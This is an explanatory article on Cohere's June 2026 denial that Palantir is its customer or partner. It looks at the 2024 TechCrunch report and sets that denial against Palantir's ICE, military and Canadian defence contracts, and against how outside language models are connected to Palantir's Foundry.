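# Cohere's June 2026 denial of a partnership with Palantir

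## What are Cohere and Palantir, and what does each sell?

In early June 2026 Cohere, a Toronto AI company, said that the US software firm Palantir was neither its customer nor its partner. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, Cohere was responding to social media posts that had revived a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the two companies were working together.

Cohere makes language models. Palantir makes software that joins up an organisation's records and, since 2023, lets language models work on them. These products fit together, so a partnership would have been commercially ordinary, which is one reason the old report was easy to believe. But a partnership would also have been awkward because of Palantir's reputation.

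### Cohere

Cohere was founded in 2019. Its founders, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. The company's main products are large language models, AI systems that read and write language. Such a model learns from a huge body of writing to predict what comes next in a passage, and a model that predicts well enough can also answer a question or summarise a contract. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. Cohere builds mainly for businesses and governments rather than the general public, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026).

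Cohere has built a few products for office use around its models. The review site Wyse lists North, a workspace where staff can hand tasks to AI agents; Compass, which searches an organisation's own documents; and an interface for programmers to build directly on the models. Cohere's website displays the logos of RBC, TD Bank, Bell, Oracle and Dell, among others. Palantir's logo does not appear there, though the display is not a customer list.

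Customers can use Cohere's models in four ways. Cohere can host a model itself, or the customer can access one through a cloud provider such as Amazon. The customer can also run a model on its own servers or in an isolated part of a cloud. These last two options, both called private deployment, keep the data under the customer's control.

A bank, for example, might want a model to read confidential loan files. After it signs a contract, Cohere sends it the software, including the model. The bank supplies the servers and specialised chips, checks that they are compatible and installs everything, with advice from Cohere's engineers. Employees' questions and the model's answers travel over the bank's internal network. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the data never leaves the customer's environment, and the customer can cut the model off from outside networks. The bank can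 also fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own documents without showing them to anyone. If the bank instead rents an isolated section of a cloud provider's data centre, it gets similar protection, though Cohere concedes that this is "somewhat less rigorous".

Cohere promises on its sales page *Private deployments* that it has "zero access" to the data its customers process. This is the selling point, but if prompts and answers stay within the customer's systems, Cohere cannot see what the customer does with the model. Any limit on use has to come from the contract or from Cohere's choice of customers.

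Model Vault is for customers who want isolation without the upkeep. Cohere manages machines set aside for a single client. The standard version is available in the United States, the European Union and Canada. A version that also encrypts data while the model is processing it is so far available only in the United States.

All this is the basis for Cohere's claim to supply sovereign AI. Definitions differ, but the term roughly means AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier or government. The Canadian government used the term when it announced a federal stake in Cohere (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

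### Palantir

Palantir began in 2003 with software to help US intelligence agencies hunt terrorists, and later began selling to businesses that had similar trouble with their data. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, lists 954 customers at the end of 2025 and $4.5 billion in revenue for the year. Governments accounted for 54% of that revenue, and customers in the United States accounted for 74%.

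Palantir's software links entries in separate databases that concern the same person, car or address. Suppose a police force keeps arrest reports in one database, images from licence-plate cameras in another and financial records in a third. Without the software, a detective who wants to know where a suspect's car has been must search each database separately and match the names and plates by hand. The software lets the detective open one page on the suspect and see the arrest, the car and the sightings together. Palantir calls the underlying map of people, things and events the Ontology.

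The police had all of those records before Palantir arrived, and they have paid the company to link them. Most of the argument about Palantir is over how much that linking matters morally.

Palantir sells two main products, Foundry and Gotham. Foundry is the general platform for joining and using an organisation's data, and all of Palantir's commercial customers use it. Gotham is for military, police and other government users. BBC Science Focus' *'Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people'* describes Gotham as a package of applications that sits on top of Foundry, which helps explain why many government customers use Foundry too. Gotham's users include the CIA and several European security agencies, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the Bavarian police have a stripped-down version designed to meet German data protection standards.

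Palantir's newer Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, is more relevant to the Cohere story because it connects a customer's data to large language models, which Palantir gets from other companies or from open-source projects. Palantir therefore has an ongoing reason to deal with firms like Cohere. Its best-known such arrangement is with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, reported that Palantir had been the US Defense Department's main channel for using Claude. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp, the chief executive, told her.

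### The objections, and Palantir's replies

Palantir says that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and that customers use its software on data they can already access. Nicolas Prettejohn, its UK head of AI, told BBC Science Focus that every client gets a completely separate copy of the software, so buying it is more like getting Microsoft Excel than joining Facebook. People often call Palantir a surveillance company, which The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, treats as a misconception. That is right in the narrow sense that Palantir's customers, not Palantir, do any surveillance that takes place. Critics mostly accept this but object that the software makes some customers much better at things they should not be doing.

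The customer they have most in mind is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), written by two American Civil Liberties Union staff members in March 2026, traces ICE's relationship with Palantir to a case management system that the company has run since 2014. The system lets agents search records from the FBI and other agencies. In April 2025 ICE added $30 million for ImmigrationOS, an extension meant to help select people for deportation and follow each case through to removal. The deal's total value has since passed $145 million.

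The tool that has drawn the most anger is an app named ELITE, which 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described in January 2026 using internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. The app fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their current address is to be correct. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. 404 Media reported that ICE was using the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

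Palantir disputes that last part. In a letter of 6 March 2026 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is not for picking out areas where many such people live. It described its role as data integration and denied building any master database across government departments. It also said the software keeps a permanent log of users' actions, which investigators can check for abuse.

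EFF replied that it had never alleged a master database. It argued that if an agent can search many databases through one screen, keeping them separate can be "a distinction without a difference". It also cited sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps, and a leaked user guide with instructions for switching off the filters and showing every target in a set. The evidence about how agents used the tool favours the critics. Palantir's letter about the tool's purpose and the testimony about its use can both be accurate, since a map that shows where particular people live also shows where they cluster.

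The Excel comparison doesn't excuse Palantir either. It is fair for a manufacturer running Foundry but poor for ELITE, which by Palantir's own description exists to locate people whom ICE may remove. Feng and Stanley use the same example, writing that nobody would blame Microsoft if border agents kept a spreadsheet. They think a supplier is more culpable when it builds something to order, and more so again when few others could have built it. ICE justified awarding ImmigrationOS without competition by calling Palantir the only supplier able to meet its needs. Some of Palantir's own staff have also had doubts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that employees discussed whether the company should drop the ImmigrationOS contract if ICE began acting outside the law.

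The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what Palantir's Maven Smart System contributed. The system combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then helps officers identify a target, suggests which unit should attack it and with what weapon, and passes the order along. Since late 2024 it has also incorporated Claude, so a language model supplied through Palantir can help draw up target lists.

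BetaKit was more cautious than the facts required when it wrote in June that the US had "reportedly" used the system in its strikes. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had already told Bloomberg TV in March that people would look back on Iran as the first large-scale combat operation driven by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and European business, told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that there is always a human in the loop and that the military is responsible for how it uses the software's output. How reassuring that is depends on what the human does. Palantir representatives indicated to the defence publisher Janes that a military can automate parts of the system to the point where a person approves the target and the software makes the connection to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave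 that approval on a phone or tablet.

The worst single incident came on the first day, when a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Early accounts blamed human error. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps still showed it that way. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. The French-language article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* summarises that report. Bloomberg's report came three months after Cohere's denial, so it played no part in the June argument. But it does show that when records are joined, an old mistake in one carries over into the combined data.

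Karp's public statements have made all of this harder to defend quietly. On a 2025 earnings call, he said that Palantir's technology helps institutions to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them", according to The Peak. In April 2026 the company published a 22-point manifesto drawn from his book, which opens by claiming that Silicon Valley owes the United States a moral debt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, noted that it also discussed a return of the military draft. Karp has sounded more cautious about domestic policing. He told Mathews in March that he was "very sympathetic" to arguments against using such products inside the United States, and that technology companies should agree limits among themselves. For the military he wanted "wide license", because US adversaries would build the same tools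 regardless. It is not obvious how the ICE contracts fit with his position on domestic use.

Canadians had their own complaint, because in February 2026 Karp used an earnings call to criticise Canada and much of Europe for failing to adopt AI, and predicted that their politics would move to the extremes as a result. Fortune (2026) pointed out that governments may have good reasons to adopt AI slowly or to prefer a domestic supplier, and that Karp had said on the same call that Palantir lacked the "bandwidth" for anything difficult outside America. Karp was also criticising a customer, since Canada's Department of National Defence had been paying for Palantir's software under a contract signed in 2020.

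## What was reported, and what did Cohere deny?

In December 2024, the US technology news site TechCrunch claimed that Cohere was working with Palantir to deploy Cohere's AI models, which would mean using them in the systems of organisations that already used Palantir's software. This account of the article, and everything below about its contents, comes from BetaKit's summary.

TechCrunch relied on a video that Palantir had posted, which reportedly showed a Cohere engineer "discussing deployments of Cohere's AI with a Palantir customer". It is unclear from this wording whether the engineer was describing work done with the customer or talking to the customer. Either way, the video was a respectable basis for a story, because Palantir had published it and a Cohere employee was speaking in it.

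The video is no longer available, and BetaKit doesn't explain when or why it disappeared. Companies often take down old publicity for ordinary reasons, so the video's absence is poor evidence that anyone had something to hide. But nobody can now check whether the engineer was talking about a finished product, a trial or a plan.

### How the claim spread

The claim was circulating well before the posts that prompted Cohere's denial. *Say Hi to Tech Bro Carney* (Holcroft, 2025), a November opinion piece in the Canadian news site The Tyee, attacked the federal government's closeness to the technology industry. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, had just joined a task force advising Ottawa on AI strategy, and the federal lobbying registry showed 14 meetings in five months between Cohere and cabinet ministers or senior Liberal staff. Holcroft found this more alarming because of Cohere's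 "reported connection" to Palantir. The piece said the Palantir customers receiving Cohere's models possibly included US defence and intelligence agencies, but it gave no evidence for that. BetaKit's description of the video doesn't identify the customer.

Around December 2025 the claim appeared on Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of discussion forums. In a post titled *Canadian government partners with a company using Palantir*, a user called ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ put the government's announcement of a memorandum of understanding with Cohere beside a link to the TechCrunch article, dated 16 December 2024. The title got the relationship backwards, since TechCrunch had reported that Cohere was working with Palantir to deploy Cohere's models, not that Cohere was using Palantir's software. Nobody in the short thread questioned it, and one person called it "unsurprising and good to know".

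Holcroft and the Lemmy user were both reacting to Cohere's dealings with the Canadian government. The report, by then about a year old, gave them another reason to distrust Cohere. Neither had new information, but both wrote about Cohere's connection to Palantir in the present tense.

*Cohere and Palantir's AI Partnership Raises Surveillance Concerns in Canada* (Fournier, 2026), a commentary dated 12 May 2026, went much further. According to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, it treated the partnership as fact and alleged that Cohere was involved in mass surveillance infrastructure targeting Canadian citizens and businesses. It also described a coming "digital control grid" that would connect digital IDs, online age checks and central bank digital currencies to monitor what everyone does online.

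A business link between Cohere and Palantir would do little to prove the surveillance allegation, which is much broader. Cohere could have supplied models to Palantir's customers for years without working on a digital ID system. To support the allegation, Fournier would need evidence such as a contract or technical document showing that Cohere's models are used in such a system, and the summary includes nothing like that. Cohere later addressed only the business link, but its silence on the surveillance allegation doesn't make that allegation more credible.

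Fournier's commentary also came out too early to be one of the posts BetaKit meant. BetaKit's article, published on Thursday 4 June, referred to multiple posts "last week", which means the last week of May. People may well have been sharing the commentary by then, but BetaKit does not name Fournier or anyone else.

BetaKit doesn't say what prompted the posts either. At about that time, the Toronto Star and then the Investigative Journalism Foundation revealed details of Palantir's defence contracts within a few days of each other, according to The Peak's *Why are security experts worried about Canada's secret Palantir contracts*. That coverage may have sent people back to the TechCrunch article, though the timing is the only evidence for it.

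### Cohere's reply

Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst answered the posts first. He publicly insisted that the companies had no commercial relationship, according to BetaKit, which paraphrases him and gives no date. On Tuesday 2 June, Cohere confirmed to BetaKit that it does not sell to Palantir or partner with it. It was a sensitive week for Cohere. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $2 billion national AI strategy in the same few days, according to the introduction to Canadaland's interview with Frosst, *A Cohere Founder on What A.I. Critics Get Wrong* (2026).

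The fullest account came in an emailed statement from Kyle Lastovica, a Cohere spokesperson, who wrote, "Palantir is not a customer or partner." This is in the present tense, so strictly it covers only June 2026. Not being a customer means that Palantir does not buy from Cohere, but "partner" is vaguer. Technology companies use the word for anything from a joint sales agreement to a logo on a website, and the quoted parts of the statement don't define it.

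Frosst's denial of any commercial relationship was broader. Taken literally, it also rules out Cohere buying software from Palantir, which the title of the Lemmy post had suggested.

Lastovica also said that Cohere had taken part in a "short-term pilot arranged at the request of a prospective customer". On this account, a third organisation had asked to try Cohere's technology before deciding whether to buy it. Lastovica did not name that organisation, and the quoted words don't describe Palantir's role. But Lastovica offered the pilot as the explanation for the TechCrunch report, so Palantir must have been involved somehow, presumably because the prospective customer already used Palantir's software.

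According to the statement, the pilot began in 2024, ended shortly afterward, did not move forward, and generated no revenue. Lastovica gave no months, so it is unclear whether the pilot was still running when TechCrunch published in mid-December.

Cohere conceded a considerable amount by accepting that there had been a project for its engineer to talk about. It disputed the project's size and whether anything had come of it. A reader who saw only BetaKit's headline, which was that Cohere says it is not working with Palantir, would probably conclude that TechCrunch had got the story wrong, but nothing BetaKit quotes from Lastovica goes that far. BetaKit's paraphrase of Frosst's earlier reply doesn't mention a pilot.

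Cohere also made the episode sound older than it was. Lastovica wrote that the TechCrunch story "dates back nearly two years", when it was less than eighteen months old. BetaKit's own paraphrase puts the pilot "several years ago", which exaggerates, since it began in 2024. These discrepancies are small and don't affect the central denial.

### The questions left open

In a follow-up, BetaKit asked Cohere why the pilot had not moved forward and how Cohere chooses the companies it works with. It also asked Palantir for comment. The article contained no reply to these requests when it was published on 4 June, and BetaKit had not added one by 25 August.

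Palantir's answer would be the most useful, because Cohere is otherwise the only source for the account of the pilot. Palantir made the video public and presumably knows what the engineer was describing. The prospective customer would know too, but nobody has publicly identified it.

The pilot may have ended because the customer found the model too expensive or not good enough, or because Cohere had doubts about working alongside Palantir. Only such doubts would be evidence of Cohere's principles. They would also have been the easiest reason to publicise in June, when people were criticising the company for the supposed connection. Cohere didn't mention any, which suggests a more ordinary explanation, although a confidentiality agreement could also explain the silence.

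Cohere's choice of customers matters because private deployment leaves it few other ways to limit what they do with its models. It has even less control over the models it has open-sourced, which others can download and run. BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, a 17 June page introducing a podcast interview with Frosst, notes that Cohere has recently open-sourced several models. An organisation could use one of these, subject to the licence, without becoming a customer or partner, and Cohere's denial would still be accurate.

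Frosst had at least two chances to say more in public that month. Canadaland released its interview with him on 8 June, four days after the BetaKit article, and BetaKit released its podcast episode nine days later. The published notes for the two episodes don't mention Palantir, but they are brief, so the subject may have come up anyway. BetaKit had recorded its episode earlier, during Toronto Tech Week, possibly before Cohere issued the denial.

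## Can the 2024 report and the 2026 denial both be true?

Both can easily be true. A language model supplier can work with a company like Palantir in ways that few people would call a partnership, and an arrangement that existed in 2024 could have ended well before 2026. It is less clear which explanation is correct.

### Five possible relations

The phrase "working with" could describe any of these:

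| Relation | What it would mean here | Who would pay whom |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Palantir buys Cohere's models for its own use, or Cohere buys Palantir's software | The buyer pays the seller |
| Formal partner | The two companies sign an agreement to build, sell or promote something together | The agreement decides, and it may involve no money |
| Reseller | Palantir sells its own customers access to Cohere's models | The customer pays Palantir, and Palantir pays Cohere |
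| Pilot participant | Cohere lets an organisation that uses Palantir's software try a model for a short time | Often nobody |
| Supplier with a shared client | One organisation buys from Cohere and from Palantir under separate contracts | The client pays each of them |

These relations overlap in practice. A reseller buys from the supplier, so it is a kind of customer, and technology companies tend to call their resellers partners. A pilot is more a stage than a separate relation. If Cohere's 2024 pilot had gone well, Palantir might have started reselling Cohere's models, or the prospective customer might have bought from each company separately. Nothing in the quoted parts of Cohere's statement shows which outcome anyone had in mind.

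The easiest case to overlook is a shared client. Two suppliers' products can work together on a client's data even if the suppliers have no contract with each other and have never spoken. This is more likely if Palantir's software easily accepts other companies' models.

### How an outside model runs in Foundry

In November 2026, Palantir listed language models available to its customers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, among others, but its table of where each model is available included none from Cohere. That counts against a current reseller arrangement, but it is poor evidence about 2024, since the list changes whenever new models come out.

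A listing wouldn't have proved a partnership either. The menu includes models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. Palantir's customers reach those models through Amazon's cloud or another hosting company, and Palantir disclaims any affiliation with the owners of the trademarks it mentions. In *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the company does not use DeepSeek itself but lets commercial customers choose their models.

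A customer that wants a model from outside the menu can connect its own. In Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP*, the company recommends this only for customers that cannot use the models on the menu for legal or compliance reasons, or that have an unusual model of their own. The procedure, with some detail from Palantir's *Integrate an externally hosted model*, is roughly this:

1. An administrator at the customer sets up a connection in Foundry, with the model's network address and the key or password it requires.
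2. The administrator adds an egress policy, which is a rule that lets Foundry send data to that outside address.
3. The administrator registers the model in Palantir's settings and caps how much the organisation and each user can use it.
4. The administrator decides which staff may use the model and, if necessary, which data it may receive.
5. Staff select the model in AIP's tools, for example when they build a chatbot.

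Once this is done, employees don't need their own access to the underlying connection, and the administrator can switch the model off at any time. A few of Palantir's built-in assistants won't run on a customer's own model, because Palantir tests them only with the models it provides.

In this procedure the model stays outside Foundry and answers requests sent to it. The customer can also host the model in a compute module, a part of the platform that runs software the customer supplies. The model can run on the customer's own hardware, including machines cut off from outside networks.

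Another method is to upload the model as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Palantir's *Container models* recommends this for models that are especially large or already trained, and a commercial language model is usually both. Once an administrator has allowed containers, the customer creates an empty entry for the model, copies the package into it and supplies an adapter, the code that lets Foundry load and query the model. According to Palantir's *Upload images with a container model*, anyone with permission to view the entry can also copy the package out. A company whose main asset is its models might well object to that, so a customer would need to check the model's licence first.

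The current registration procedure dates from March 2026, too late for Cohere's pilot. Palantir's *Register an LLM using function interfaces* describes an older method that takes more programming. The customer's developer writes a small function that passes each request to the outside model, then registers that function in Foundry. It isn't clear whether the pilot used this method, or used Foundry at all.

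Palantir charges no additional platform fee when a customer connects its own model. If another company hosts the model, that company bills the customer directly. None of this requires the model's maker to sign anything with Palantir.

### A bank that buys from both

Suppose a bank licenses a Cohere model to read confidential loan files and runs it on its own servers. Such a customer would be ordinary, since Cohere lists financial services among the industries it serves. The bank also pays for Foundry, which it uses to link each borrower's loans, payments and correspondence. Its compliance department won't let loan files go to a model hosted by another company, so the bank has the kind of reason Palantir accepts for letting customers bring their own models.

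The bank's administrator gives Foundry the address of the server running the Cohere model, permits the connection and registers the model for the lending team. A loan officer then asks why a borrower has fallen behind on payments. Foundry finds the relevant records and sends them to the model with the question. The model writes an answer, and Foundry displays it.

The bank pays Cohere and Palantir under separate contracts, and the two companies pay each other nothing. Cohere could therefore truthfully say that Palantir was neither its customer nor its partner, even while the loan officer was reading the answer. Cohere might not know about the connection, because under private deployment it cannot see what the bank does with the model.

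Small changes to the story would create a different relationship. If the bank were still deciding whether to buy the model, this would be a pilot. If Palantir had bought access to the model and charged the bank for it, Palantir would be a reseller. If the two suppliers had signed an agreement to build and advertise a standard connection, they would be formal partners. If Palantir licensed the model for its own staff, it would be a customer. The loan officer could see the same screen in all of these cases except the last.

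This makes it hard to work out a business relationship from a video. Suppose a Cohere engineer helped the bank set up the connection, and Palantir filmed the engineer talking about it. Viewers would learn that the two products worked together, but not which companies had signed agreements with each other. Still, the film would take more cooperation than the bare example, because Palantir would have to want the publicity and Cohere would presumably have to let its engineer take part. The real video is therefore decent evidence that the companies had some contact in 2024.

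### Anthropic's announced partnership

Anthropic's deal with Palantir is an example of a formal partnership from the same period. On 7 November 2024, less than six weeks before the TechCrunch report on Cohere, the two companies announced an arrangement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to the technology newsletter IT Brew (2024), they issued a joint press release and said the deal would give Palantir's AIP access to Claude within AWS.

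SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that the companies intended the models for US intelligence and defence agencies, which would use them to find patterns in large amounts of data and to review documents. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would be available through a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6. The US government uses that rating for cloud systems that can hold secret information. Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir the approved software and AWS the computers.

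BetaKit's account of the TechCrunch report on Cohere rests on one video and mentions no press release or named customer. Palantir publicised its deal with Anthropic and posted a video of a Cohere engineer, so it would probably have announced a formal partnership with Cohere if there had been one. This is only moderate evidence against one, because companies sometimes keep such agreements quiet, particularly in defence.

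The later history of the Anthropic deal shows how a relationship can end for one customer and continue for others. Around January 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In early March The Information, a technology news site, reported that this had put Anthropic's partnership with Palantir at risk.

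Palantir was already involved in the dispute. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, alleged that Palantir had passed on a sensitive question from Anthropic about whether the military used its models in the mission to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic disputed this. According to Mathews, it said it had not discussed specific operations "with any industry partners, including Palantir", apart from routine technical matters. So even during the dispute, Anthropic still called Palantir a partner, a term that Cohere rejects.

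A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). As a result, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. In August a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, though Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation in Washington.

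Sankar said on CBS on 11 October that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the replacements came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. In an interview published less than three weeks later by Stratechery, a technology newsletter, Sankar said, "We still work with Anthropic." Constantin also reported that Palantir had done a lot of work since the dispute to let customers swap models safely.

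Someone who had heard only the CBS interview could easily have concluded that Palantir and Anthropic had stopped working together. Sankar's two statements are compatible because the first was about the Pentagon and the second was about Palantir's business as a whole. Whether the statements about Cohere are compatible also depends on which period and which customer each one covers.

### Three readings of the Cohere case

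The most likely explanation is that people mistook a short pilot for a continuing partnership. Cohere's account supports this, as does the lack of any announcement like Anthropic's. Cohere had an interest in playing the episode down, but Palantir and the prospective customer know what happened and could contradict a false account, so inventing a pilot would have been a serious risk for little gain.

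TechCrunch may not have made the mistake, since a reporter could fairly describe a company in the middle of such a pilot as working with Palantir. Lastovica gave BetaKit no end date. If the pilot ran from September to October, it was over when TechCrunch published on 16 December, but if it began in early December, it could have run into 2025 and the report would have been accurate when published. Either way, people who wrote in late 2025 and 2026 as though the companies were still working together were probably wrong.

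BetaKit wrote that the engineer was discussing "deployments", in the plural, which fits this reading slightly less well because Cohere admits to one pilot. But a single pilot can involve several installations, and the engineer may have been talking about plans, so the plural is weak evidence against this reading.

Cohere and Palantir may also have had a partnership that ended before June 2026. In a weak sense they did, since the pilot was a relationship of sorts and it ended. They could have had something more substantial, such as a signed agreement or a paying customer, that lasted into 2025 or beyond. Cohere's denial would still be accurate, because it is in the present tense.

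The rest of the statement makes the stronger version hard to believe, because Lastovica attributed the TechCrunch report only to the failed pilot. If there had also been a larger deal, the statement would be seriously misleading even if every sentence in it were correct. There is no known evidence of such a deal. A contract would be good evidence, as would a Palantir model menu from late 2024 or 2025 that lists Cohere.

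The remaining possibility is that the denial is accurate but narrower than it sounds. It covers Cohere's dealings with Palantir. Cohere didn't say that its models never run alongside Palantir's software, though many readers will have taken the denial to mean that. An organisation like the bank could be using both today without making the denial false. Frosst's broader claim, that there was no commercial relationship, would also be true, because the bank's two suppliers have no commercial relationship with each other.

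The documentation supports this reading, since Palantir has made it fairly routine to connect an outside model. It is also commercially plausible, because both companies sell to large organisations with sensitive data. But nobody has publicly named an organisation that runs a Cohere model with Foundry.

Calling the denial evasive on this ground would be unfair, because it answered the claim people had made, that Cohere was Palantir's partner. No supplier can promise that none of its clients also buys from Palantir, especially a supplier that cannot see how clients use its product. Cohere could, however, say whether its contracts and usage rules allow clients to connect its models to Palantir's software. People who object to Palantir on moral grounds would learn more from that than from another denial.

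The first and third readings may well both be right. The 2024 project could have been a pilot that led to nothing further, while some other client has since connected the two products without disclosing it. To show that Cohere's denial was false, a critic would need different evidence, such as a partnership agreement still in force in June 2026 or a current sale from one company to the other.

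## Why was Palantir already an issue in Ottawa?

Canada's Department of National Defence (DND) had been a Palantir customer for seven years when Cohere issued its denial. In late May 2026, around the time people began sharing the old TechCrunch report again, journalists revealed that one DND contract had grown to three times the value the department had given Parliament. The timing made a link to Palantir more awkward for a Canadian AI company. Nothing published about the contracts involves Cohere, so they are not evidence of such a link.

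### How a $1 million trial grew

Palantir opened an Ottawa office in 2013, and for several years the federal government denied using its products. In 2017, the Department of National Defence and Public Safety Canada told the CBC, the public broadcaster, that they had never bought or used them. The CBC had found two former Public Safety employees who listed Palantir's software among their duties on LinkedIn.

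Hemmadi (2019) revealed Palantir's first known Canadian federal contract in *Controversial data-mining firm Palantir signs million-dollar deal with defence department*, an article for The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The Department of National Defence (DND) signed the contract on 28 March 2019 for $997,434 (amounts are in Canadian dollars). It let the Canadian Special Operations Forces Command, whose units handle hostage rescue and counter-terrorism, try Palantir's Gotham software for a year. Special forces staff ran the software on their own secure network, with on-site help from Palantir.

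No other company could bid. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* gives the reason as "exclusive rights" and lists the product as the "Palantir Intelligence Processing Tool". This is close to circular, since only Palantir can sell Palantir's tool, and it leaves open the more important question of whether a rival product could have done the job. DND told Hemmadi that "few companies worldwide" had developed this type of software, which implies that some had.

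Objections to Palantir's work for US police and immigration authorities were already well known. Ottawa had put the company on a list of 74 firms that could bid on federal AI projects, and applicants had to describe how they handled ethical questions. A government spokesperson told Hemmadi that officials had considered factors such as the company's work with US security agencies, but The Logic later reported that procurement rules had kept them from considering Palantir's work for US law enforcement.

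When Palantir's trial contract ended on 27 March 2020, DND awarded the company a larger contract the same day for the same software and the same command. The new contract started at $14.36 million, again without competition. *Canada Spent $46.8 Million on Secret Palantir Contract for Special Forces*, a Deep Dive article that draws on federal records and on reporting by the Investigative Journalism Foundation (IJF), a Canadian newsroom, gives the date. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The Defence Department had a $14M contract with Palantir for data management* that DND did not renew the trial contract, which is true only in the formal sense that its replacement was a separate contract.

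A few months earlier, Palantir had made David MacNaughton, a former Canadian ambassador to Washington, president of its Canadian subsidiary. In September 2020, the federal ethics commissioner found that MacNaughton had broken conflict-of-interest rules by meeting senior officials to offer Palantir's help with the pandemic. The finding did not concern the special forces contract, but it probably added to doubts about how Palantir won business in Ottawa.

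DND then raised the contract's value by amending it. The amendments paid for more users, software support, specialised services and travel by Palantir staff. If the special forces wanted more analysts to use Gotham, for example, DND could invite offers from several companies, but a new supplier would have to replace a system the analysts already rely on. It would be much easier to agree a price with Palantir for the extra users and add it to the existing contract. Since DND had never held a competition, no rival got to bid on any of this work.

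Accounts differ on the number of amendments. The Deep Dive and The Peak both count twelve, while the IJF's report refers to "over a dozen", according to a passage reproduced in The Canary's *Canadian special forces Palantir deal reveals decay of Western 'democracy'* (2026). The Deep Dive reports that the twelfth amendment, in March 2025, added $5.8 million and brought the total to $44,384,072. The IJF's figure for October 2025 is also about $44.4 million, so if DND made a thirteenth amendment by then, it added little or no money. Twelve is therefore the best count for the rise from $14.4 million to $44.4 million.

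DND told the IJF in spring 2026 that it had spent $46.8 million on the contract, about $2.4 million more than the contract was supposedly worth. The published accounts don't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that the figures are from different dates and DND amended the contract again between October and the spring.

The contract's value could have tripled without waste, because software licences cost money every year and the contract was still running five years after DND signed it. DND has refused to disclose the terms. Without the contract's original length and the number of users, outsiders can't tell whether DND was paying more each year or had kept paying for longer.

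### What DND told Parliament

The 2020 contract stayed out of public view for more than five years. In May 2025 Cheryl Gallant, a Conservative MP, filed a written question about the government's use of Palantir. The answer Parliament received in September put the contract at almost $14.4 million. DND had supplied the starting value, which was accurate but badly misleading about the cost, because the twelve amendments had already raised the contract's value to $44.4 million.

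DND also withheld everything about the use of Palantir at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, saying the information was "proprietary to the United States Government". According to The Deep Dive, internal air force records show Palantir and another US contractor working on the Maven system for NORAD radar across Canada's air defence regions. The US military used the same system in Iran to help choose targets, which is presumably much more contentious than using it to watch for incoming aircraft.

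The department has given different reasons for the secrecy. In 2025 its spokesperson Andrée-Anne Poulin told Hemmadi that the cause was an error on the government's contracts website. In 2026 another spokesperson, Kened Sadiku, declined to explain, citing national security. The contract's internal label was "not for public disclosure", which is hard to reconcile with a website error unless the label itself was the error.

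Hemmadi's 2025 article also included a statement from the government that it no longer used Palantir's software. This is hard to believe of Gotham, since DND had extended the contract that March and was still reporting spending on it a year later. The statement makes more sense if it referred to Foundry, which DND had tested on and off between May 2022 and March 2024.

The Foundry test ran into early 2024, the year of Cohere's pilot with an unnamed prospective customer. Palantir had hundreds of customers, and no known document shows Cohere's models in DND's systems, so it would be only a guess that DND was the customer in the pilot.

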